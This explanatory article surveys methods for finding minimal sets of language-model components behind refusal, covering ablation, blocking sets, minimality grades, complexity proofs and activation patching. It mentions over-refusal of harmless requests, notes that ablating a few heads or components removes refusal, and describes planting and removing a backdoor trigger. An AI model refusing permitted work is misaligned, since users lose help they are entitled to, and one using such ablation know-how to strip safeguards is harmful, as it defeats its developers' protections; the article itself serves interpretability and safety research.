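# Search algorithms for finding minimal parameter subsets responsible for safety behaviour

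## Language model components, refusal, and the search problem

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, and this refusal is the safety behaviour that researchers most often try to trace to particular parts of a model. They want to find the smallest set of parts that can account for it, and they need an efficient way to search because there are far too many combinations to try.

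A small set of components would give an auditor something definite to inspect. *SafeEvo* (2026), for example, looks for a sparse set that can express refusal in isolation, then follows it across versions of the model saved during safety training. Such a set could also help developers who train a finished model further on new data (fine-tuning), since even small updates can weaken refusal. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) located a set of safety components and did not update it while fine-tuning the model for helpfulness. The share of harmless answers to AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, fell from 95.0% to about 94%, compared with 89.3% under an ordinary fine-tuning method.

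Repair is another motive. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies the parts involved in refusal to rescale their weights and make the model safer. Yu and colleagues also removed a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase they had planted in a model. Removing 0.42% of the model's neurons cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.4% on prompts unlike those used to plant it. But if refusal depends on a few components, damaging them can end it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) suggest that this concentration may help explain why refusal is brittle.

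### The parts of a transformer

The standard design for language models is the transformer. For each token it carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any height it is simply the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers below have added. Each layer adds twice. Leaving out some details of scaling, a layer turns the incoming stream $x$ into the outgoing stream $x'$ like this:

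$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

The attention step consists of several attention heads running in parallel. Each head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that each head can be treated as adding its own output to the stream, which is equivalent to the textbook description of joining the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. An experimenter can therefore delete one head's output without changing the other terms in that sum. The effects on behaviour need not be additive, however, because every later layer takes the altered sum as its input.

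The MLP step (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each token's stream separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number back to the stream.

Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and each layer has 14,336 MLP neurons, for a total of 458,752. Each neuron has three weight vectors of length 4,096. The formula in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), three times stream width times neurons per layer times layers, gives about 5.6 billion MLP weights, which is most of the model. Other models of this size are similar. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers of 32 heads,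 or 1,152 heads, for its 8-billion-parameter model. In both models, groups of four heads share some of their weights, so the heads are not fully separate.

A search has to fix its unit, or granularity, before it starts. Yu and colleagues allow single weights, neurons, heads or whole layers, and Zong and colleagues also work with blocks of four consecutive layers. "Component" here means whichever unit the search keeps or removes. The choice matters a great deal for the number of subsets:

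| Component | Number in Llama 3 8B | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Block of four layers | 8 | 256 |
| Layer | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| Attention head | 1,024 | about $10^{308}$ |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | about $10^{138{,}000}$ |
| MLP weight | about 5.6 billion | about $10^{1.7\ \text{billion}}$ |

Searching over coarse units makes the search computationally feasible but the result less precise. A block of four layers contains 57,344 neurons, and a search over blocks cannot distinguish a block in which all of them matter from one in which only fifty do.

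### How refusal arises, and how it overshoots

A language model is first trained on a huge amount of general text. Whether and when it refuses depends largely on post-training, in which developers train it on example answers and on judgements about which answers are better. To teach refusal, they adjust the weights so that a refusal becomes more probable after a harmful request. RealSafe-R1-7B, one of the models that Zong and colleagues studied, was safety-trained on roughly 15,000 examples, about 10,000 of them direct harmful requests and 5,000 of them jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards. The training objective does not specify where in the network the change should occur, so researchers have to locate refusal by experiment.

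Training of this kind can cause over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful request on the surface. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program. The experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) indicate that stock refusal sentences in the training data contribute to the problem by encouraging a model to rely on superficial cues. They also indicate that training on the reasons for refusing, without the stock sentence, reduces false refusals with little loss of safety.

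Over-refusal can mislead a component search, because a model that refuses everything also refuses every harmful request. Zong and colleagues copied all the MLP weights of RealSafe-R1-7B into the matching model without its safety training. The hybrid refused 19 of 30 harmful prompts from one benchmark, but also 11 of 30 harmless prompts. When they copied the attention weights instead, the hybrid refused 5 of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. A second pair of models showed no over-refusal under the same treatment, though the researchers had only five suitable harmless prompts to test it on.

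### Scoring a refusal

The simplest way to score refusal is to look for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) used a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted an answer as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. This method is quick, but it can count compliant answers as refusals and miss answers that don't comply. One answer in the paper's collection opens with a refusal and then outlines the forbidden plan. Another, to a request for proof that the Earth is flat, politely explains that the Earth is round without using any of the listed phrases.

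A cheaper score needs no written answer at all. Models tend to begin their refusals in the same few ways, so Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that open them and take the log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

Here $R$ is the set of refusing first tokens and $p_t$ is the probability that the answer starts with token $t$. Computing the score takes a single pass through the model. However, the score can be high even when the model complies. In their settings for Llama 3, $R$ contains only the token "I", which also starts "I'm happy to help", the opening of the flat-Earth answer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares a list of refusing tokens such as "Sorry" and "cannot" with a list of complying ones such as "Sure" and "Here", though "I" is still among the refusing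 tokens.

The third option is a judge model, a second language model that classifies the whole answer. Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the tested model answers instead of refusing. In component studies, the "attack" may be just an ablation, which removes a component's contribution.

Attack success rates depend heavily on who or what scores the answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated evaluators score the same 1,040 answers, which came from two Llama models under one attack. The evaluators' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human labeller found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 answers, so the whole spread came from the other 112. On one evaluator's five-point scale, counting only the top score as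 a success, instead of any score of 3 or above, lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Two evaluators ranked the two models' vulnerability in opposite orders. One had missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews, while the other had counted refusals as successful attacks because they mentioned bombs.

Judges agree with human readers more on some kinds of answers than on others. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its mistakes counted a safe answer as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they often did little better than chance on answers that attacks had produced. That sample was hard because people labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most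 of the easy refusals. Still, ablation can distort a model's text much as an attack can, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is only weak evidence that it will be accurate in a component search.

Scoring is least reliable when the model breaks down outright, because phrase matching counts gibberish as compliance and a judge may count it as a safe answer. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found that the attack success rate typically peaked at about three ablated heads. It fell after that because the model began to produce nonsense, which their scoring counted as failed attacks. Yu and colleagues had the same problem in a control run on their backdoor. The planted behaviour disappeared completely, but the model's accuracy on a school mathematics test was 0%, compared with 72% in the successful run. A refusal score therefore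 needs to be paired with a measure of general ability.

### The search problem

Let $N$ be the set of all components at the chosen granularity, and $S$ any subset of it. The behaviour score $v(S)$ measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour when only the components in $S$ are intact, while the experimenter ablates the rest or leaves them as they were before safety training. With a refusal rate over $m$ harmful prompts as the score,

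$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i(S),$$

where $r_i(S)$ is 1 if the model refuses prompt $i$ and 0 if it does not. A threshold $\tau$ turns the score into a yes-or-no test: $S$ passes if $v(S) \ge \tau$. If the intact model refuses 98 of 100 prompts, a researcher might set $\tau$ at 0.9 and look for the smallest $S$ that still passes. "Smallest" has several grades, and one can also search from the other end, for components whose removal from the full model stops refusal. Zhou and colleagues define "safety parameters" in that second spirit, as the $K$ parameters whose ablation most reduces the probability of refusing. Their definition fixes the size of the set in advance and leaves open whether fewer would do.

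The threshold makes the problem precise but somewhat arbitrary. The refusal rate is estimated from a sample of prompts, and the standard error of a rate $p$ over $m$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. At a true rate of 0.9, that is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 5.5 with 30, the most that Zong and colleagues used per condition in their main experiments. When two sets have nearly equal scores, a different sample of prompts can easily change which one meets the threshold.

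Testing every subset is infeasible. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3 8B have $2^{1024}$ subsets, about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. A machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{27}$. Restricting the search to small sets still leaves many candidates, with 523,776 pairs of heads, about 178 million triples, and around $3 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten.

No one can run a billion tests a second, because each test means altering the model, generating an answer to each prompt token by token, and scoring the answers. For Llama 2 7B, which also has 1,024 heads, Zhou and colleagues estimated that ablating each head once and generating up to 128 tokens per answer would take about 850 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about 50 minutes per head. At that rate, testing every pair of heads would take about 50 years. Faster hardware would shorten the time but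 wouldn't change how quickly the number of combinations grows. Their method cut the 850 hours to 6 by generating no text and instead measuring how far each ablation shifted the model's internal activity on harmful prompts. A shift in activity is only indirect evidence of a change in refusal, so they still had to generate answers to confirm the effect of ablating the chosen heads.

Practical methods either test a tiny fraction of the subsets or replace the test with a measurement that takes less compute. Activation patching replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another run and measures the change in output. Spectrum-based fault localization, a technique from software debugging, leaves the model unaltered and ranks components by how closely their activity is associated with refusal over many ordinary runs. Greedy ablation repeatedly removes the component whose removal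 changes the score most. Delta debugging, also from software engineering, divides the set into parts, discards any part the behaviour does not need, and repeats with finer divisions until no single remaining component can be removed without losing the behaviour.

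## What makes a set of components sufficient, necessary or minimal

Calling a set of components "responsible" for refusal can mean that they are sufficient to produce it, that the full model cannot refuse without them, or that safety training changed them. A search can establish one of these claims without establishing the others.

We can define sufficiency and necessity using the score $v(S)$ and the threshold $\tau$. A set $S$ is sufficient if $v(S) \ge \tau$, meaning that the model still refuses when the experimenter ablates everything outside $S$. A set $B$ is a blocking set if $v(N \setminus B) < \tau$, meaning that removing $B$ from the full model stops refusal. A component is necessary to the full model if it is a blocking set by itself.

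### AND pairs, OR pairs and the effect of training

Suppose only two components, $a$ and $b$, affect refusal. They form an AND pair if the model refuses only when both are intact. For example, $a$ might detect that a request is harmful, and $b$ might turn that signal into a refusal. They form an OR pair if either one is enough, as when two heads have the same function.

| | AND pair | OR pair |
|---|---|---|
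| Smallest sufficient sets | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ |
| Smallest blocking sets | $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ |
| Removing one from the full model | refusal stops | no change |
| Restoring one when both are ablated | no change | refusal returns |

A researcher who ablates one component at a time finds both members of an AND pair and neither member of an OR pair. Restoring one component at a time to an ablated model gives the opposite result. So a component that makes no difference when ablated alone may be either irrelevant or half of an OR pair.

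Finding what safety training changed requires a second model, the one from before that training. For example, general pretraining may have already produced $a$ in an AND pair, with safety training adding only $b$. Ablating components of the finished model would identify both, but transplantation, which copies weights from the finished model into the earlier one, would identify only $b$ because the earlier model already has a working $a$. Safety training also slightly changes many weights unrelated to refusal, so a list of every changed weight would be far too long.

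There is evidence that some of the components behind refusal form during pretraining. *SafeEvo* found refusal circuits (sparse sets of connected components) in models that had only been pretrained. The circuits could express refusal in isolation, and setting their outputs to zero left refusal rates of 0% to 0.63%. Ablating random components at the same density raised harmfulness much less. Later safety training therefore cannot have created these circuits, though it may strengthen or rearrange them.

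A set that passes a sufficiency test may not be strictly necessary. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports tests of both properties on one set of edges, the connections that carry one part's output to another, using 64 harmful prompts. The intact model refused 93.8% of the prompts, and deleting a direction associated with refusal from its internal activity cut that to 6.3%. Keeping the original values on 3,000 of about 261,000 edges brought refusal back to 95.3%, so those edges were sufficient by any reasonable threshold. But when the experimenters ablated the same edges and left the rest alone, the model still refused 20.3% of the prompts, or 13 of the 64, so something outside the set could evidently produce refusal on those.

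### Sufficient for which inputs, and by what measure?

Sufficiency depends on the inputs, the score and the values that replace the ablated components. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured all three effects on small image classifiers. One classifier recognises handwritten digits with 34 neurons, in layers of 13, 11 and 10. They removed its neurons one at a time, leaving each one out if the output score for the correct digit stayed within 2.0 of the full network's on three sample images. This left 12.6 neurons on average.

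They then used verification software, which can prove a property for a continuous range of inputs, to check the same sets on every image that differed from a sample by at most 0.01 per pixel. Only 19.2% of the sets passed. For the study's other three networks, between 9.5% and 46.5% passed. When every removal required a proof, the digit sets grew to an average of 15.8 neurons and all of them passed, but a search took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

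Changing the score had a larger effect on size. The network needed an average of 5.2 neurons to preserve at least half of the correct digit's lead over the runner-up, and 25.6 to keep all ten output scores within 4.0 of their original values. A researcher could therefore report that a sixth of this network suffices, or three quarters of it, depending on how they define the behaviour. Researchers studying refusal have the same freedom when they choose whether to score the first token or the whole answer.

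Whether a set is sufficient also depends on how the removed neurons are ablated. In a separate experiment with a tighter tolerance, setting them to zero gave sets of 20.0 neurons, and setting them to their averages gave sets of 19.2. Only 58.0% and 55.7% of these sets, respectively, still worked when the removed neurons could take any of the values they have on slightly altered images.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found a similar gap for inputs instead of components. A digit classifier read an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 held-out images, but fifteen were needed to reproduce them on all 4.3 billion combinations of block values. Simas also describes a controller with two hazard sensors. Either sensor can be removed if they always agree, but both are needed if they can disagree. Similarly,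 two attention heads that respond identically to every prompt in a small test set could look like an OR pair until someone tries prompts on which they differ.

Nobody can yet prove such properties for a model the size of Llama 3 8B. Hadad and colleagues note that transformers are still very hard for verification software to handle, and their largest network had 72 components. So when a set of components in a language model is called sufficient, it has only been shown to be sufficient on the prompts tested.

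### Four grades of minimality

The set of all components is always sufficient, so a useful sufficient set must also be small. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that uses exclusive or (XOR), written $\oplus$. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value combined with itself gives 0.

The network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and has six components:

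$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The output is the XOR of all six components' values. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0, which leaves $x_2$. Removing a component replaces its value with 0. A set is sufficient if the output is still $x_2$ for every input with all other components removed.

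The weakest grade, quasi-minimality, requires that the set works and has at least one member whose removal breaks it. The whole network qualifies, because removing $v_1$ leaves 0. So does $\{v_1, v_6\}$, even though $v_6$ does nothing. A quasi-minimal set may therefore contain any number of components that do nothing.

A set is locally minimal, or 1-minimal, if it works and removing any single member breaks it. For example, $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ works because it gives $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1 = x_2$. Removing $v_1$ leaves $x_1 \oplus x_1 = 0$, and removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ leaves $x_2 \oplus x_1$, so the set is 1-minimal. However, removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which still gives $x_2$.

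Hadad and colleagues mistakenly present $\{v_1, \ldots, v_5\}$ as a set that is quasi-minimal but meets no stricter condition. The set is also locally minimal, because removing $v_1$ leaves 0, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ leaves $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and removing $v_4$ or $v_5$ leaves $x_1$. This correction makes local minimality look weaker than it did in the original example, since a locally minimal set can be five times as large as necessary even in a network of six components.

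Subset-minimality closes this loophole by requiring that no proper subset is sufficient, however many members one removes at once. The set $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal because it gives the correct output, $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, while its proper subsets give $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, which are all wrong. However, the smaller set $\{v_1\}$ is also sufficient, and it is cardinally minimal because no set with fewer members is sufficient.

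Going through all 64 subsets of the network gives these totals:

| Grade | Condition on a sufficient set | Example | Sets that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | some single removal breaks it | $\{v_1, v_6\}$ | 16 |
| Locally minimal | every single removal breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | no proper subset works | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller set works | $\{v_1\}$ | 1 |

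The network also shows that "necessary" is ambiguous. Removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ from the full network changes its output, so all five count as necessary under single ablation. Yet $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ are both sufficient and share no component, so no component belongs to every sufficient set. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) distinguishes "circuit ablation", which removes neurons from the full network, from a "necessary circuit", which shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Calling a circuit necessary in this sense is a much stronger claim, and ablating the full model does not establish it.

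### The number of tests for each grade

Binary search can find a quasi-minimal set among $n$ components in about $\log_2 n$ tests, or 10 for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3 8B. The behaviour is present when no components are removed and absent when all are, so in any ordering there is a point at which removing one more component breaks it. The search finds such a point by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range and keeping the half where the behaviour is present at one end and absent at the other.

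The set that the search returns depends heavily on the order in which it removes components. In the XOR network, if the search removes from $v_1$ upwards, it first tries dropping $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, and then $v_1$ alone. Both attempts fail, so it returns the entire network, with $v_1$ as the breaking point. In the reverse order, it successfully drops $v_6$, $v_5$ and $v_4$, fails when it also tries to drop $v_3$, and returns $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$.

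A search can test each of the $n$ components once, removing it if the rest still work without it. This search passes through a quasi-minimal set, but its final set may not be locally minimal. Suppose one head suppresses refusal and another counteracts the suppressor. If the search tests the counteracting head first, removing it leaves the suppressor unopposed and refusal fails, so the search keeps it. The search then removes the suppressor. The counteracting head is now unnecessary, but it stays in the final set because the search doesn't test it again.

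Repeating the pass until nothing more can go solves this, and it guarantees a locally minimal set. If each pass removes only one component, the total is

$$n + (n-1) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2},$$

which is of order $n^2$. For 1,024 heads that is 524,800 tests, about as many as it takes to test every pair of heads. Most searches should need far fewer passes than this worst case.

However, no number of repeated passes guarantees subset-minimality. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network that computes $r(x) - r(x) + x$ for inputs between 0 and 1, where $r$ is a standard neuron function that leaves positive numbers unchanged. The first two terms come from separate neurons and cancel. Removing either one changes the output, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would not. The network can contain any number of these cancelling pairs. With 50 pairs, one-at-a-time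 removal keeps 101 neurons when one would be enough.

A brute-force search can confirm that a set is subset-minimal by testing every proper subset, which takes about a million tests for a set of 20 components. To confirm cardinal minimality, the search must test every smaller set drawn from the whole model.

### Monotonicity

All the trouble in the last few examples comes from sets that stop working when they gain a member. The set $\{v_1\}$ works and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ does not. A test is monotone if this never happens:

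$$\text{if } S \subseteq S' \text{ and } v(S) \ge \tau, \text{ then } v(S') \ge \tau.$$

Under monotonicity, every locally minimal set is subset-minimal. Suppose a locally minimal set $S$ has a proper subset $T$ that works. Some component $i$ is in $S$ but not in $T$. Then $T$ lies inside $S \setminus \{i\}$, so by monotonicity $S \setminus \{i\}$ works too. This contradicts the local minimality of $S$, which requires that removing $i$ break it.

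Monotonicity also means that one pass is enough. The search keeps a component only if the current set fails without it. The final set is a subset of that earlier set, so it also fails without the component. A search over 1,024 heads therefore needs 1,024 tests instead of up to 524,800.

The order of testing still affects the answer. For example, a model might refuse if $c$ is intact, or if $a$ and $b$ both are. This behaviour is monotone, and its subset-minimal sets are $\{c\}$ and $\{a, b\}$. A search that tests $c$ first will remove it and finish with $\{a, b\}$, while one that tests $a$ first will finish with $\{c\}$. Two researchers could therefore get correct but disjoint answers from the same model.

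Ordinary ablation does not guarantee monotonicity, and a later section describes measured failures. Even if $S$ works with every outside component set to zero, refusal can fail when one of those components returns to its natural value, because that value may suppress refusal.

Hadad and colleagues build a monotone test by requiring $S$ to work for every combination of values that the outside components could take over a chosen range of inputs. A component added to $S$ takes its natural value, which the test already covered, so the larger set also passes. This argument requires the range to include all the inputs under test, and the allowed combinations to include any mixture of values that components take on different inputs. The second condition is demanding because the components in a real network all respond to the same input and their values tend to move together.

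### Using blocking sets to find the smallest sufficient set

If the test is monotone, a set is sufficient exactly when it is a hitting set for the blocking sets, meaning that it shares at least one member with each of them.

To show that a sufficient set $S$ hits every blocking set, suppose it has no member in common with some blocking set $B$. Then $S$ lies inside $N \setminus B$, so by monotonicity $N \setminus B$ is also sufficient, which contradicts the assumption that $B$ is a blocking set. For the other direction, suppose $S$ hits every blocking set but is not sufficient. Then removing everything outside $S$ stops the behaviour, so $N \setminus S$ is a blocking set that $S$ does not hit, which is again a contradiction.

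It follows that the smallest sufficient set is the smallest set that hits every blocking set. Likewise, the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that hits every sufficient set. Suppose a model refuses when $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$ are intact, while a fourth component $d$ has no effect. The minimal blocking sets are $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$. To hit both, a set needs $a$ and either $b$ or $c$, so the smallest sufficient sets are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$, neither of which includes $d$.

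This helps because blocking sets are often small even when sufficient sets are large. Hadad and colleagues remove components from the full network one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and record which removals break it. A standard solver then computes the smallest set that contains at least one component from each of these blocking sets. Every sufficient set must also contain one from each, so the size of the solver's set is a lower bound, even before anyone has found a sufficient set. If the solver's set itself passes the test, it is cardinally minimal and the search can stop.

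They tried this on the 34-neuron digit network, using 50 separate images and the strict test. Removing up to three neurons at a time required at most 6,579 tests per image, which they ran in parallel on 14 workers. The lower bound never exceeded the size of the set found by a single pass, and in some runs the two were equal, which means the single pass had found a smallest set. In other cases the solver's answer passed the strict test. Binary search was the fastest but found larger sets, and the hitting-set method was the slowest.

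For language models, the method is practical only with coarse components. The 32 layers of Llama 3 8B form 5,488 singles, pairs and triples, which is manageable if scoring each one takes little compute, but its 1,024 attention heads form far too many triples to test.

The method can also fail badly if the test is not monotone. In the XOR network, each of $v_1$ to $v_5$ blocks the output by itself, so the smallest set that hits all five blocking sets is $\{v_1, \ldots, v_5\}$. This set passes the test. The method would therefore return it as the smallest sufficient set, even though $v_1$ alone is enough.

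### How hard the problem is in general

Adolfi and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could avoid this much computation. They studied multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network used in the MLP step of a transformer, treating each neuron as a component and ablating it by setting its activation to zero. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most $u$ neurons reproduces the network's output on a given input. A proposed set is easy to check on a single input, but no known algorithm finds one in time polynomial in the size of the network.

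The proof turns a graph into a network. One layer has a neuron for each point of the graph, and the next has a neuron for each line. A line's neuron fires only if both of its endpoint neurons are intact, and the output neuron fires if at least $k(k-1)/2$ line neurons do. To keep the output neuron firing with the fewest neurons, one has to choose $k$ points that all connect to one another. For $k = 4$, that means 4 point neurons, 6 line neurons, and the input and output, or 12 neurons in total. Finding such a group of points, called a clique, is an NP-complete problem. The network has only four layers however large the graph is, so limiting depth does not make the search easy.

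Several related questions are hard too:

- Requiring the set to work on every possible input makes the problem harder still, because even checking a proposed set means ruling out all the inputs on which it might fail. Simas proves a similar result for inputs: it is already hard to certify that a single one can go.
- Finding a small set whose removal changes the output is NP-complete for a given input, as is finding a small set to patch.
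- Counting the sufficient sets of a given size is at least as hard as finding one.
- No efficient method can guarantee a sufficient set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage one cares to name. This does not by itself exclude a method that always comes within, say, a factor of two.

These results assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved efficiently. On 28 November 2026, *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described the question as unsolved, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished AI breakthroughs.

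The binary search finds quasi-minimal sets efficiently. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains the mixed record of existing tools. They point to a widely used algorithm by Conmy and colleagues (2023), which removes components one at a time if the effect is small. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal sets, which look convincing but can contain many superfluous parts. An efficient search can also find neurons that are active on one group of inputs and quiet on another, even if the neurons must also affect the output. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can find even one subset-minimal set, whatever its size, when the test is not monotone.

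The hardness results limit what a search for refusal components can guarantee, but they don't mean it will fail in practice. They concern the worst possible network, and a trained model may be easier to search than one built from a clique problem. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the experimental evidence so far points the other way. If a model has many redundant routes to refusal, a search is more likely to find one, but there are then many competing answers. The proofs also require an exact match with the network's output, whereas a refusal search usually accepts any set that scores above a threshold. For the NP-complete versions, solvers developed for other hard problems often work well in practice.

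The results also concern how the required computation grows with the number of components, so they matter little when that number is small. With eight blocks of layers, a researcher can test every subset. Adolfi and colleagues prove something similar for a shortlist of components drawn from a large model. Checking whether removing any combination of the listed components changes the output is hard in general, but the computation required depends mainly on the length of the list. A list of ten heads has 1,024 subsets, so testing them all takes no more work than ablating each of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads once.

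## Activation patching: testing components by replacing their activity

Activation patching is one way to shortlist components. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts that lead to different behaviour, copies one component's activity from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Deleting a component shows only that the model depends on something the component supplies, while patching also narrows down what it supplies through the choice of prompts.

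### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The procedure uses a clean prompt, which brings out the behaviour, and a similar corrupted prompt, which does not. For refusal, the clean prompt is the harmful one because the model refuses it. For example, the clean prompt might be "Write a letter to threaten my neighbour" and the corrupted prompt "Write a letter to thank my neighbour".

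1. In the clean run, the model processes the harmful prompt, and the experimenter stores the activity of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the harmless prompt, and the experimenter records the refusal score.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the harmless prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activity with its stored value from the clean run. All later components recompute as usual.

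The normalized effect is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored refusal. Suppose the score is the log-odds that the answer begins with a refusal token, and it is 4 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one. If patching one head raises the harmless prompt's score to −3.5, the effect is $(-3.5 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.25$. If patching another head lowers the score to −6.5, the effect is −0.05, so that head's activity on the harmful prompt works slightly against refusal. Repeating the third run for every head and averaging over many pairs of prompts gives an average effect for each head.

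The measured effect depends heavily on the scale. In probabilities, the same three scores are 98.2% for the clean run, 0.25% for the corrupted run and 2.9% for the patched run, so the first head's effect is 0.027 instead of 0.25. But the same shift of 2.5 in log-odds from a starting point of −1 would raise the probability from 27% to 82%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using a difference of logits, the raw token scores that the model converts into probabilities. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and these additions carry over roughly linearly to the logits.

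Measuring probability also makes it hard to detect components that oppose the behaviour. In the example, a head that suppresses refusal can lower the probability by at most 0.25 percentage points, because the probability cannot go below zero. Zhang and Nanda found that probability missed a head known to work against the correct answer, while the logit difference detected it. The correct answer's probability in the corrupted run averaged only 0.03, and a head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected.

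Logit differences can also mislead when a patch simply damages the model. The damage pushes the model's output towards an even spread over all tokens. On a harmless prompt, where the refusal score starts very low, this raises the score and can look like partial restoration.

### Restoring and corrupting

The patched run above restores a component by putting its activity from the harmful prompt into a run on the harmless one. An experimenter can also corrupt a component by putting its activity from the harmless prompt into a run on the harmful one and checking whether refusal weakens. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetrical.

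As with ablation, corrupting one component at a time finds both members of an AND pair and neither member of an OR pair, and restoring one at a time does the reverse. One example adds a third component, which takes its input from the pair and is the only one of the three that affects the output directly. Corrupting and restoring both find this component because the whole signal passes through it. AND structures can arise in a transformer when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads work in parallel, including backup heads that take over when another fails. Someone who does not yet know the circuit has to try both corrupting and restoring components to avoid missing some of them.

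Patching a single component can restore the behaviour even if that component is not a sufficient set in the sense defined earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's value from the clean run brings back the answer, because that value already reflects what the head copied. Ablating everything except the neuron would lose the answer, because the neuron would have to compute its value from ablated inputs.

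Restoration therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a place where all the necessary information is present at once. For refusal, that could be a single late component that receives a result computed by many earlier ones. Corrupting one component in the clean run is closer to the earlier definitions, because it tests whether that component is a blocking set by itself.

### What to put in a component's place

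Experimenters have four common ways to replace or corrupt a component's activity:

| Method | Source of the new values | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | none | zero may be a value the component rarely takes |
| Mean | the component's average over a set of prompts | the average may match no real prompt |
| Resampling | the component's activity on another prompt | finds only what differs between the two prompts |
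| Noise | a run with random noise added to the prompt's token vectors | the model never met such inputs in training |

In the noise method, the noisy run is the corrupted run, and the experimenter restores components in it one by one.

Resampling gives the most control, but it misses components that respond in the same way to both prompts. Suppose the model refuses to write a threatening letter only if one component detects a threat and another detects that the target is a person. Both example prompts mention a neighbour, so the second component has the same activity in each run, and swapping it changes nothing even though refusal depends on it. A third prompt about threatening a chess piece would reveal it. Setting components to zero might also reveal it, but the results might then include every component the model needs for reading English.

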